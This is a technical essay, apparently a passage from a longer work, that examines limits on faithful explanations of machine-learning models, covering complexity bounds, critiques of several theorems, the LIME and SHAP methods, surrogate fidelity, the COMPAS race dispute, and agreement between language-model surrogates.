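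A coding argument shows why performance matters. Suppose that $e$ is a completely faithful explanation of an AI that gives each possible output $y$ a probability $q(y \mid x)$ after receiving the input $x$. Anyone with $e$ and $x$ can work out these probabilities and use them to build a code in which likely outputs have short codewords. The codeword for $y$ takes about $\log_2 (1/q(y \mid x))$ bits. The explanation and the codeword together are enough to reconstruct $y$ from $x$, so on average

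$$|e| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{q(Y \mid X)}\right] \;\gtrsim\; \mathbb{E}\left[C(Y \mid X)\right]$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ are an input and a correct output drawn from the environment, and $C(Y \mid X)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $Y$ from $X$. The $\gtrsim$ means that the inequality holds up to comparatively small terms. The middle term is low when the AI predicts correct outputs well. If correct outputs take 10,000 bits to describe on average, and the AI's predictions reduce this to 4,000, a faithful explanation needs at least about 6,000 bits.

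Unlike the Complexity Gap Theorem, this inequality could show that a particular model has no short exact explanation. But 6,000 bits is only about 750 characters of plain text, or one paragraph. The bound can never be much larger than the length of a typical output, because a program that contains $Y$ can simply print it. The inequality therefore cannot rule out a one-page exact explanation of a chatbot that writes one-page answers, and it rules out almost nothing for a model that only accepts or refuses loans.

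Treating a large batch of inputs as a single input could strengthen the bound. The explanation would then have to account for all the correct outputs, which might contain a great deal of information. But using this version requires knowing how far the best program could compress those outputs, and no general method can determine that.

Suzuki and Wang conclude that most applications should give up complete faithfulness and explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter. This is plausible for systems that produce text or images, but it would be too pessimistic for some simpler models, such as a random forest trained on FICO credit data that a decision tree with four leaves reproduced exactly.

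### Parity and the choice of language

Whether a function looks simple also depends on the language of the explanation. For example, a model might take 20 yes-or-no features, written as 1 and 0, and return 1 if an odd number of them are 1. A one-line program computes this function, called parity, by adding up the features and returning the remainder after division by 2.

A decision tree that tests one feature at a time needs $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 leaves to reproduce this model exactly. If a path tested only 19 features, changing the remaining one would still change the answer. So every path must test all 20 features, and each input needs its own leaf. Because changing any feature changes the answer, a sufficient reason for any output of this model must also include every feature.

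Allowing the tree to test sums of features makes it much smaller:

| Language | Size of an exact description of 20-bit parity |
|---|---|
| Tree that tests one feature at a time | 1,048,576 leaves |
| Tree that tests whether the sum of all features exceeds a given number | 21 leaves |
| Ordinary program | One line |

This doesn't contradict the earlier point that translating between programming languages adds only a constant, because that point applies to languages that can express any program. Trees with tests on single features cannot repeat an operation or store a running total, so no fixed addition to the tree can make up the difference.

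A short program can read a tree or a list of rules and apply it, so a function with a small exact tree also has a short program. Therefore, if $K(f)$ is very large, no exact tree, rule list or formula for $f$ can be short. Even when $K(f)$ is small, there may be no explanation in a form that a judge or a loan applicant would understand.

Short programs can be hard to understand too. Rao treats complexity as a measure of the mental effort needed to understand a function, and classes every function below some complexity threshold as interpretable. But a fairly short program could play perfect chess by working through every possible continuation of the game. No computer could finish the search in practice, and reading the program would not tell anyone why a particular move was best. Kolmogorov complexity does not measure how long a program takes to run or whether its user learns anything from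 it. Suzuki and Wang make the weaker assumption that shortness is necessary for understanding but not sufficient.

The numbered version of Rudin's argument assumed that the black box's function has no form that people can understand. Parity shows that this assumption must specify which forms count. Someone who accepted only ordinary decision trees would judge parity beyond human understanding, although a child can learn the rule.

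### Inputs that never occur

Rao also considers average error over inputs drawn from some distribution, such as the applicants a bank receives. Rao states in Lemma 2.15 that for any explanation with complexity below $K(f)$, both the worst error on any input and the average error are greater than zero. This is correct for the worst error, but it fails for the average when the distribution doesn't cover every possible input.

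For example, suppose the first of a lender's 20 yes-or-no features records whether the applicant is a company. The model rejects every individual, and its answer for each of the 524,288 possible company profiles was set by a coin toss. If only individuals apply, the explanation "the model rejects everyone" has an average error of zero. It is a few words long, while $K(f)$ is almost certainly close to 524,288 bits.

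The proof goes wrong in recovering the model from a simpler function that matches it on the inputs that occur. It adds corrections for all the other inputs and assumes the result is shorter than $K(f)$ bits. In the lender's case, the corrections alone take about 524,288 bits. The same mistake undermines Rao's next theorem, that a perfect explanation needs exactly $K(f)$ bits, when "perfect" means an average error of zero.

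When inputs are continuous quantities, such as exact temperatures, zero average error may not guarantee that two functions match exactly, even if the distribution covers the whole range of inputs. The functions can differ at a single temperature without affecting the average.

The lemma's failure helps anyone who wants a simple explanation, because much of a model's complexity may concern inputs that never occur. Vidal and colleagues' pruned trees, for example, are far smaller than the exact trees because they ignore such inputs. But nobody can rely on such an explanation for unfamiliar inputs, such as the first company to apply to the lender.

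Rao reaches a similar conclusion for models whose outputs at any two inputs differ by at most $L$ times the distance between those inputs. An explanation of such a model can divide the inputs into a grid and give one output for each cell. Suppose each feature runs from 0 to 1, $L$ is 1, and the explanation may be wrong by at most 0.1. Then a grid of 64 cells is enough for two features, but this method uses about 1.1 trillion cells for ten. If the data lie on a surface with fewer dimensions, the explanation needs cells only along that surface, so the number of cells depends mainly on the surface's dimension.

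These figures are also upper bounds. A model that always returns 0.5 is perfectly smooth in any number of dimensions, and one number explains it exactly. This example refutes the lower bound that Rao states for every smooth function, which implies that any explanation of the constant model has some error.

Rao applies the theory to regulation and argues that no legal framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. The argument assumes that no short programs compute the functions of highly capable models. Even if none do, the Complexity Gap Theorem, like Rudin's argument, proves only that a short explanation is wrong about at least one input, and many regulators would consider a single error negligible.

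### How well a short program can imitate a random function

Rao uses randomly chosen functions to show that errors can be large as well as unavoidable. Theorem 2.21 concerns a model with $n$ yes-or-no features, where a coin toss determines each of the $2^n$ outputs. It states that, with probability at least $1-2^{-n}$, every explanation of at most $2^n - n - c$ bits is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs, where $c$ is an unspecified positive constant.

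The theorem's figure of 25 per cent cannot be right. With ten features, there are 1,024 outputs, and the theorem covers explanations of up to about 1,014 bits. An explanation could store 1,000 of the outputs and guess the other 24. Even if every guess were wrong, it would err on only 2.3 per cent of the inputs.

In such a small case, the instructions for reading the stored list might take more than the 14 spare bits, so the theorem could still hold because of its unspecified constant. The constant cannot save the theorem for larger models. With 20 features, an explanation can store a million of the 1,048,576 outputs and return a guess for the rest, so at most 4.6 per cent of its outputs are wrong. That leaves more than 48,000 bits for the instructions.

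The mistake is in the last step of the proof. Rao first shows that any one explanation has a probability of at most $e^{-N/8}$, or about $2^{-0.180N}$, of matching a random function on at least three quarters of its $N = 2^n$ inputs. Rao then multiplies this by the number of explanations of up to $k$ bits, which is almost $2^{k+1}$, and concludes that the result is tiny. But when $k$ is close to $N$, the result is about $2^{0.82N}$, which is useless as a bound on a probability because it is greater than 1. The argument works only if $k$ is below about $0.180N$.

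An exact count gives a slightly higher threshold. The number of functions that differ from a given explanation on at most a quarter of the $N$ inputs is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N/4} \binom{N}{i} \;\le\; 2^{h(1/4)\,N}, \qquad h(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

The function $h$ is called the binary entropy, and $h(1/4)$ is about 0.811. All the explanations of up to $k$ bits together can therefore come within 25 per cent of at most $2^{k+1+0.811N}$ functions, out of $2^N$. With probability at least $1-2^{-n}$, a random function is not among them if

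$$k \;\le\; \bigl(1 - h(1/4)\bigr)N - n - 1 \;\approx\; 0.189\,N - n - 1$$

So the corrected threshold is about 0.189 bits per output, less than a fifth of the figure in the theorem, and it is close to the best possible. It is known in coding theory that a single collection of about $2^{0.189N}$ output tables can be enough to match any function on at least 75 per cent of its outputs. A short program could find such a collection by exhaustive search, so an explanation would only have to state which table to use.

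The same reasoning gives a threshold for any error rate $\varepsilon$ below one half, namely $1-h(\varepsilon)$ bits per output:

| Share of outputs the explanation may get wrong | Bits needed per output | Bits needed for a random function of 20 features |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1,049,000 |
| 1% | 0.919 | 964,000 |
| 5% | 0.714 | 748,000 |
| 10% | 0.531 | 557,000 |
| 25% | 0.189 | 198,000 |

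Accepting some errors shortens the explanation more than the original theorem implied, but 198,000 bits is still far too long to be readable, especially for an explanation that is wrong a quarter of the time. Rao's general point about random functions therefore still holds after the correction. It applies to a trained model only to the extent that the model behaves like a random function. Rao suggests that complex AI systems may do so in certain regions of their input space, but gives no evidence of how large those regions are.

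### Why local explanations can be simpler

A local explanation has to match the model on fewer inputs, so it never needs to be longer than a global one of the same accuracy. Rao proves this by observing that any global explanation is also a local explanation of every neighbourhood, and that its largest error within a neighbourhood cannot exceed its largest error overall. The best local explanation of a given length is therefore at least as accurate as the best global one.

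An exact explanation can also be much shorter when most features are fixed. A tree that covers all 20 features of the parity model has about a million leaves. For an applicant who can change only three of those features, a tree with eight leaves is exact.

How much simpler a local explanation can be depends on the size of the neighbourhood. For a smooth model, a single output is accurate enough within a distance of $\delta/L$ from the input, where $\delta$ is the largest acceptable error. Rao claims that for larger neighbourhoods, of radius $r$, the length of the explanation grows only with the logarithm of $Lr/\delta$. The proof divides the neighbourhood into small regions and describes a program that looks up the output for each, but it doesn't count the stored outputs as part of the explanation's length. With $d$ features, there may be on the order of $(Lr/\delta)^d$ of these outputs,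 and a smooth model can have unrelated outputs in different regions. Doubling the radius in ten dimensions may then make the list about a thousand times longer.

A short local explanation is useful only if the reader knows where it applies. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative? (2025)* argues that current local explanations of complicated models provide no information about the decision function unless one assumes that the function is simple or the explanation is stable nearby. For example, an explanation that gives only the slope of the output at one input fits countless functions that differ everywhere else. The objection doesn't apply to sufficient reasons, because each one guarantees the same output for a stated set of inputs.

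### When a local method recovers the whole model

Sometimes a local explanation turns out to be an exact global one. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, worked out when this happens for eight popular methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP. They showed that all eight fit a simple model $g$ to the black box $f$ around an input $x_0$:

$$g^* = \operatorname*{argmin}_{g \in G}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim Z}\, \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

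$\xi$ is a random change to the input, $Z$ is the distribution of these changes and therefore defines the neighbourhood, and $\ell$ measures the disagreement between $f$ and $g$. For all eight methods, $G$ is the family of linear models, but the methods differ in how they change the input and measure disagreement.

If $f$ belongs to $G$ and the changes reach every possible input, the best-fitting $g$ is $f$. Han and colleagues use this to test explanation methods. A method passes if it can exactly recover a black box that is simple enough to belong to $G$.

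Not all eight methods pass for continuous inputs. Suppose a lender's score is $2 \times \text{income} + 5 \times \text{debt}$, and an applicant has an income of 10 and a debt of 1. Methods that add small random amounts to the features, or measure the slope directly, return the true weights, 2 and 5. LIME, KernelSHAP and several others multiply the features by random numbers, often 0 or 1. They return each weight multiplied by the applicant's value, 20 and 5. These are the correct contributions of each feature to this applicant's score, but someone who mistook them for the model's weights would wrongly conclude that a unit of income matters more than a unit of debt.

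Han and colleagues show that a small change to the formula for disagreement fixes this for linear models. Even with that change, switching features on and off can miss a feature's effect. If a model computes $\sin(\pi x)$ and the input is $x = 1$, the output is 0 whether the feature keeps its value or becomes 0, so the method cannot detect that $x$ has any effect, although the output is 1 at $x = 0.5$. When the inputs can only be 0 or 1, there are no intermediate values to miss, and the on-or-off methods can recover a linear model.

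Han and colleagues tested the prediction on World Health Organization data on life expectancy, with 20 features and 2,938 records. They trained an ordinary linear regression, treated it as the black box, and explained its outputs for 100 test cases. The two methods based directly on slopes, Vanilla Gradients and SmoothGrad, recovered the regression's weights. LIME, KernelSHAP and three other methods returned the weights multiplied by the inputs, as the theory predicted.

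### Why no local explanation is best everywhere

Most black boxes are not linear, so a linear explanation cannot recover them. Han and colleagues define the distance between a black box and a family of simple models as the worst error of the best member of the family:

$$d(f, G) = \min_{g \in G}\; \max_{x}\; \ell(f, g, x)$$

Let $d(f, G)$ be the smallest worst-case error, over all inputs, that any explanation in the class $G$ can achieve for the model $f$. The "no free lunch" theorem states that, however well an explanation from $G$ fits one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least $d(f, G)$. This follows from the definition, because every explanation in $G$ has an error of at least $d(f, G)$ on some input, and one can choose a neighbourhood that contains that input.

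For example, let $f(x) = |x|$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, and let $G$ contain all straight lines. The best line is the constant 0.5, which has a maximum error of 0.5, so the distance is 0.5. The line $g(x) = x$ is exact near $x = 0.6$, but at $x = -1$ it gives −1 instead of 1, an error of 2. Similarly, a line fitted near $x = -0.6$ would be exact there but wrong for positive $x$.

This explains why two methods can disagree about the same decision without either being wrong, since they may approximate the model over different neighbourhoods. It also makes the methods hard to rank, because the ranking depends partly on the test. Han and colleagues tested seven methods on a neural network trained on the life-expectancy data, changing the features each method identified as unimportant and measuring the effect on the output. LIME, KernelSHAP and the other methods that multiply features did best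 when the test replaced features with zero, while Vanilla Gradients and SmoothGrad did best when it added random noise.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. If the distance $d(f, G)$ is very small, one explanation may be good enough for every neighbourhood, and if $f$ belongs to $G$, the distance is zero and the theorem rules out nothing. It therefore doesn't rule out an exact tree, because the family of trees contains a perfect copy of the forest. Rudin's premise that a black box has no understandable form amounts to claiming that $d(f, G)$ is above zero for every family $G$ that people can read. Han and colleagues leave the choice of family to studies of what users understand.

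## What agreement with the model does and does not show

Rudin warns that a surrogate can match a model in nearly every case while using completely different features. This problem concerns her more than the occasional wrong output.

### A surrogate that names the wrong feature

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, 500 each in districts A and B. Its model rejects anyone who has defaulted on a loan and accepts everyone else. Defaults are common in district A and rare in district B. Someone who sees only the applicants' records and the model's decisions proposes the surrogate "reject everyone in district A".

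| District | Applicants | Rejected by the model | Rejected by the surrogate | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 475 | 500 | 25 |
| B | 500 | 25 | 0 | 25 |

The surrogate agrees with the model on 950 of the 1,000 applicants, so its fidelity is 95 per cent. It also reproduces 95 per cent of the rejections and 95 per cent of the acceptances, so averaging the two rates doesn't expose its flaw, as it did for the surrogate that accepts everyone. This surrogate uses the applicant's district, which the model never does. A rejected applicant who trusted the surrogate's explanation might move to district B, but the model would still reject her.

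If all 500 people in district A had defaulted and nobody in district B had, the surrogate would have a fidelity of 100 per cent. Testing it on more applicants from the same two districts would not reveal the mistake as long as the correlation held.

Changing the district while holding the default record fixed exposes the surrogate's reliance on district. If a tester switches every applicant's district and runs both models again, the surrogate's decisions all change while the lender's stay the same. Fidelity on the altered records is 5 per cent, or zero if the original correlation was perfect.

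The same test works for any feature with two values. Let $I(f)$ be the share of applicants whose output from the model $f$ changes when the tester switches the feature, and $I(g)$ the same share for the surrogate $g$. If the two models disagree on a share $\varepsilon$ of the original records and a share $\varepsilon'$ of the altered ones, then

$$|I(f) - I(g)| \le \varepsilon + \varepsilon'$$

This holds because if the switch changes only one model's output for an applicant, the models must disagree about that applicant either before or after the switch. In the lender's case, $I(f)$ is 0, $I(g)$ is 1, $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 and $\varepsilon'$ is 0.95, so the two sides are equal. If both error rates had been 1 per cent, the surrogate would have misstated the share of applicants affected by their district by at most two percentage points.

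Surrogate methods that generate their own inputs are less likely to make the district mistake. TREPAN, for example, draws each feature's value separately, which breaks many of the correlations in the data. If district and default record were independent, the rule about districts would agree with the lender's model only half the time, while the rule about defaults would always agree. But artificial inputs may be unrealistic. No real applicant has a record that combines a district A postcode with "district B", and a complicated model's response to such a record may reveal little about how it treats real applicants.

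The same problem affects explanations in words. Researchers can score these by asking readers to predict the model's outputs, but readers told that the lender rejects people because of their district would predict correctly for 95 per cent of the real applicants. The score can indicate which features the model uses only if readers must also predict its outputs for altered applications.

### What agreement on every input settles

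A model's output depends on a feature if there are two inputs that differ only in that feature and get different outputs. Suppose that $x$ and $x'$ are two such inputs for the model $f$. If the surrogate $g$ is exact, then

$$g(x) = f(x) \neq f(x') = g(x')$$

so the surrogate's output depends on the feature too. The same reasoning works in the other direction. An exact surrogate therefore depends on the same features as the model, and Rudin's warning about completely different features cannot apply to it in this sense.

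An exact surrogate can mention a feature that makes no difference to its output. The lender's rule could be written as "reject people in district A who have defaulted, and reject people in district B who have defaulted". Switching the district never changes the rule's output, so a tester can discover from the surrogate alone that the district is irrelevant.

An explanation can agree with a model on every input without showing the steps the model takes. For example, one lending model might check only the applicant's default record, while another might also add ten points for living in district A, use the total in several calculations, and subtract the ten points before deciding. Both compute the same function, but a regulator who prohibits lenders from processing the district at all would object only to the second. The regulator would have to look inside the models to tell them apart.

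The argument also assumes that a tester can change one feature at a time. If every input contains both a person's age and date of birth, and the system rejects records where they conflict, no two valid inputs differ only in age. A surrogate that uses age can then give the same output on every valid input as a model that uses date of birth.

Almost complete agreement offers less protection than exact agreement against errors about which features matter. Suppose a model has 30 yes-or-no features, including one for the applicant's district, and the district matters only for applicants with one combination of the other 29. A surrogate that ignores the district can match this model on all but one of about a billion inputs. Someone who concluded from the surrogate that the district never matters would be wrong, although very few people would be affected.

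### How much a random sample can prove

The earlier bound of one disagreement in a thousand, after 3,000 random inputs without any, comes from a short calculation. Suppose the model and the surrogate disagree on a share $p$ of inputs. The probability that $n$ inputs drawn independently at random contain no disagreement is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the largest disagreement rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

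$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded up. To be 95 per cent confident that the disagreement rate is below one in a million, a tester needs three million inputs without a disagreement.

This bound assumes that the tester chose the surrogate before drawing the sample. If the tester tries many surrogates and keeps one that fits the sample perfectly, the fit may be partly luck. With $M$ candidates, the bound rises to about $(3 + \ln M)/n$. For a million candidates and 3,000 inputs, the bound is 0.56 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. If the chosen surrogate also fits a fresh sample of 3,000 inputs perfectly, the 0.1 per cent bound applies again.

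*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, 2024) applies guarantees of this kind to decision trees that imitate parts of language models. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that with high probability the tree is wrong on only a small share of inputs. The paper's formula for the sample size also allows a few disagreements in the sample, but the result can be too small. For 1,001 candidates, one permitted disagreement and a target error of 1 per cent, the formula gives 1,161 inputs for 95 per cent confidence. If the candidates' errors are independent, the chance that at least one candidate with an error above 1 per cent passes can be about 10 per cent, twice the intended 5 per cent. The mistake is in a step of the proof that replaces the sample size with a smaller number, which weakens the requirement.

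These guarantees apply only to the distribution the sample came from, so they cannot reveal the district mistake. If district and defaults are perfectly correlated, the surrogate will agree with the model on all 3,000 applicants, and the tester can correctly conclude that it errs on fewer than one in a thousand applicants of this kind. But the surrogate is wrong about every applicant whose district the tester switches. A larger sample from the same distribution would tighten the one-in-a-thousand bound without revealing this error.

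### COMPAS and race

The dispute over COMPAS, a risk score whose formula is secret, is partly about the difference between imitating a model's outputs and identifying the features it uses. In May 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and matched them with criminal records. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted anything above 4 as a higher score.

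ProPublica predicted which of 6,172 defendants got a higher score by fitting a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. The features were race, sex, age band, number of earlier offences, seriousness of the charge, and whether the person reoffended within two years. Being black had a weight of 0.477, with a standard error of 0.069. ProPublica concluded that black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score when the other features were the same.

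The 45 per cent figure is correct for only one kind of defendant. For a man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge and has no earlier or later offences, the regression gives a 17.9 per cent probability of a higher score if he is white and 25.9 per cent if he is black. For a man under 25 with five earlier offences, the probabilities are 75.5 and 83.3 per cent, so the black defendant is only about 10 per cent more likely to get a higher score.

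Rudin objects that ProPublica treated its regression as an explanation of COMPAS and concluded that COMPAS depends on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. In her view, COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlations with age and criminal history. Race would then play the same role as the district in the lender's case. The maker of COMPAS, equivant (formerly Northpointe), also criticised "misspecified regression models" in its *Response to ProPublica*.

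Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to reconstruct part of COMPAS from the Broward County data. The COMPAS documentation describes a weighted sum in which only age and age at first arrest can lower the score. If so, the lowest scores at each age should lie on a straight line, but they lie on a curve. Along that curve, the general risk score falls by about 0.056 points per year of age up to 33, by 0.032 between 33 and 50, and by 0.021 after that.

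They subtracted this age effect from the score, then used four kinds of model to predict the remainder from age, criminal history and, in half the tests, race. The table shows the typical size of the prediction errors.

| Model | Error without race | Error with race |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.572 | 0.562 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 |
| Boosted trees | 0.520 | 0.506 |
| Support vector machine | 0.522 | 0.514 |

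Including race in models that imitate COMPAS reduced their errors by less than 3 per cent. Rudin and colleagues therefore suggest that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. They acknowledge that only the company can verify this, because they lacked, for example, all 22 questionnaire answers about work, education and drug use that feed into the scores. The small reduction in errors also cannot prove that COMPAS ignores race or close substitutes for it, because a model that imitates COMPAS without race may use different features from COMPAS.

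Rudin and colleagues' criticism that ProPublica assumed a straight-line effect of age does not fit the published regression, which divides defendants into three age bands and so needs no such assumption. The bands are crude, however. On Rudin and colleagues' curve, age lowers the score by about 0.74 points between 26 and 44, yet the regression treats these ages as identical. If black defendants within a band were younger on average, the regression would attribute part of the effect of age to race.

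ProPublica did not claim that COMPAS takes race as an input. Its main article, *Machine Bias*, says that race is not one of the 137 questions. Its *Technical Response to Northpointe* explains that the regression was meant to identify a possible relationship between race and the scores. The regression suits that purpose better than it suits imitating COMPAS, because it includes later offences, which COMPAS could not have used. It therefore compares defendants with similar records and similar later behaviour. But *Machine Bias* also says that the test "isolated the effect of race", which readers could easily take as a claim about how COMPAS works.

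ProPublica's best-known finding compares the scores with what defendants later did, so it does not depend on a surrogate. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, 805 of 1,795 black defendants (44.9 per cent) had been scored as higher risk, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23.5 per cent). Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in ProPublica's data that inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent, but correcting it had little effect on these error rates.

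Rudin and colleagues reply that a model based on age alone would be just as unfair by this measure. Their reply shows that unequal error rates are not evidence that a model uses race, but the inequality may still be unacceptable. The two sides are partly answering different questions, since a score can burden one group more than another without containing any information about group membership.

The test that exposed the district rule would not settle the matter either. COMPAS has no question about race, so changing a defendant's race while keeping all the answers the same cannot change the score. A more useful test would change answers that correlate with race, such as how hard the person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. Outsiders cannot run this test, and they do not know which answers affect the score. Rudin refers to more than 130 factors, but equivant's *Official Response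 to Science Advances* states that most of the 137 items are not used to predict risk.

Rudin and colleagues also cite Fisher and colleagues, who searched all the models that approximate COMPAS well for those that depend on race the most and the least. When many surrogates fit about equally well, an organisation can publish one that makes its model look fairer than it is.

### Language models that give the same answers

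Many companies let customers use their language models but not inspect them, so researchers may study an open model and hope that their findings also apply to a closed one. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works for eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. None of these models was trained to imitate another, so they are surrogates in a looser sense than a TREPAN tree.

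The main test used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each of 3,270 prompts, the researchers calculated how strongly each model favoured "yes" over "no". They then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded the change:

$$\ell(x) = \log \frac{P(\text{yes} \mid x)}{P(\text{no} \mid x)}, \qquad \Delta_i = \ell(x) - \ell(x_{-i})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $x_{-i}$ is the prompt without sentence $i$, and $\Delta_i$ measures how much that sentence affects the model's output. For every pair of models, the researchers compared the values of $\ell$, and separately the values of $\Delta_i$, using $r^2$, the share of the variation in one model's values that a straight-line formula can predict from the other's.

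The median $r^2$ was 0.718 for the answers and 0.451 for the effects of deleting sentences. Randomly shuffling the sentence effects gave 0.175, and repeated measurements suggested that the highest achievable value was at least 0.913. The models' agreement about which sentences mattered was therefore well above chance but far from perfect. Deleting single words instead lowered the median for the effects to 0.168 but barely changed the median for the answers.

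These figures seem to show that models agree more about answers than about reasons, but separating the questions by their correct answer changes the picture:

| BoolQ questions | Median $r^2$, answers | Median $r^2$, sentence effects |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "yes" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "no" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Correct answer is "yes", and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
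| Correct answer is "no", and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Much of the agreement on all questions comes from the models favouring "yes" when the answer is yes and "no" when it is no. This produces two widely separated clusters of values and a high $r^2$, even if the models' confidence is barely correlated within each cluster. Subtracting one value of $\ell$ from another removes most of this effect. The last two rows do not prove that models agree more about reasons, because keeping only questions that both models get right narrows the range of answers, which tends to lower $r^2$.

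Both measures compare outputs, the first on the original passages and the second also on passages with a sentence removed, much as the tester ran the lender's model on records with a switched district. If two models had the same value of $\ell$ for every possible passage, their sentence effects would also be identical. The lower figure therefore means that agreement on complete passages does not reliably predict agreement on altered ones.

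The average also does not show the large differences between questions. Chlenski and colleagues tested how often the open model Qwen 2.5-14B could identify the sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o. In the one-third of questions where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, Qwen succeeded 82 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for guessing and 63 per cent for choosing a sentence by word overlap. For the remaining questions, Qwen's success rate was 47 per cent. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not indicate when its explanation would transfer to GPT-4o, so a researcher would need to examine the sentence effects.

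Surrogates agreed with their targets more on predictions than on the effects of deleting sentences in 360 of 385 comparisons across seven test settings. All the tests involved choosing from a few fixed answers, but most people use language models to write longer texts. The study also left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because they don't provide the probabilities it needed. The surrogates had not been trained to match their targets, so the results do not establish how well a surrogate trained to do so would identify the sentences that matter.

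### Agreement with the model and accuracy about the world

A surrogate with high fidelity may also be a poor guide to the task the model performs. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions. The surrogate accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in those predictions. The table shows how much of the variation in the actual costs each model accounted for.

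| Model | Share of variation in actual costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on the costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate trained on the network's predictions | 0.67 |

The network outperformed the ordinary linear model because it captured some non-linear pattern in the costs, which a linear surrogate cannot reproduce. Someone who read the surrogate to learn what drives insurance costs would have done better to fit a linear model directly to the data.

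The surrogate unsurprisingly did worse than the ordinary linear model. Least squares finds the linear model with the smallest squared error on the actual costs, so a linear model fitted to anything else can at best equal it on the same data. TREPAN's trees were more accurate than those C4.5 built directly from the data, but C4.5 does not search for the best possible tree, and TREPAN could use the network to label extra examples.

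The size of the gap is more surprising. If both linear models had the best possible fit on the data used for scoring, the difference between them, 0.11, would equal the part of the network's total error of 0.13 that a linear formula could correct. A linear correction would then have raised the network's score from 0.87 to 0.98, and it is hard to see why training would not have produced such an easy improvement. The surrogate may have done badly on one particular test set. Eshbaugh gives no error bars for this experiment, so the exact figures deserve less weight than the general point.

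A second experiment, on Californian house prices, did include repeated runs. Eshbaugh trained the network on districts in the middle 80 per cent of incomes and tested it in that range and in the richest and poorest tenths. The surrogate accounted for about 65 per cent of the variation in the network's predictions in both the middle and richest groups. Its typical error in predicting prices was 0.199 higher than the network's in the middle group, but 0.086 lower in the richest. The network predicted prices less accurately in the richest districts, which were outside its training range, and the stable fidelity score did not reveal this.

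### Unequal fidelity across groups

An overall score can also hide that explanations are worse for some groups than others. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured this on four data sets, with a neural network and a logistic regression as the black boxes. Neither the black boxes nor the surrogates received direct information about group membership. For the neural network, the table shows how many percentage points fidelity for the worst-served group fell below the average.

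| Prediction | Groups compared | LIME | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above 50,000 dollars | Two sexes | 6.9 | 1.1 |
| Passing the bar exam | Five racial groups | 21.4 | 11.5 |
| Death in intensive care | Two sexes | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Reoffending | Two racial groups | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The gaps were large for the bar exam and small for intensive care and reoffending. They were usually smaller when the black box was a logistic regression, which a linear surrogate can imitate more easily. The worst-served group was sometimes the majority. In the income data, LIME's fidelity differed by 20.6 points between the sexes, but was only 6.9 points below average for the worse-served sex, which must therefore have made up about two-thirds of the records.

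SHAP had no fidelity gaps when it used all the features, because its scores for any input add up to the black box's output by design. Its perfect fidelity is therefore no evidence that SHAP divides the output correctly among the features. Gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues limited SHAP to fewer features, as people often do to make explanations readable.

Retraining LIME with more weight on its errors reduced the gaps between groups on three of the four data sets, but balancing the groups in the decision trees' training data made little difference on most of them. Making the black box fairer also helped. For the bar exam, it reduced the average gap for decision trees from 7.4 points to 0.8. But the fairer network was easy to imitate because it predicted that more than 99 per cent of students would pass.

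Equal fidelity does not guarantee that a surrogate gives an accurate picture of how a model treats different groups. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the surrogate misstates the difference between two groups' rates by

$$\bigl(\bar g_A - \bar g_B\bigr) - \bigl(\bar f_A - \bar f_B\bigr) = \bigl(\bar g_A - \bar f_A\bigr) - \bigl(\bar g_B - \bar f_B\bigr)$$

where $\bar f_A$ is the share of group A that the model rejects, $\bar g_A$ is the share that the surrogate rejects, and the other symbols have the same meaning for group B. The lender's surrogate has a fidelity of 95 per cent in each district. But its errors are all wrongful rejections in district A and all wrongful acceptances in district B, so they add up instead of cancelling out. The model rejects 95 per cent of applicants in district A and 5 per cent in district B, a difference of 90 points, while the surrogate puts the difference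 at 100.

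## Whether explanations of the model's internal steps escape the problem

Even a surrogate that matches a model exactly may hide the model's steps. For example, a ReLU network can be described exactly by a formula for each region of its input space, but each formula multiplies all the layers together, which hides what each layer does. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out the algorithm inside a trained network, argue that an explanation should be faithful to the computation. They test a proposed algorithm by comparing outputs and by changing values inside the network while it runs.

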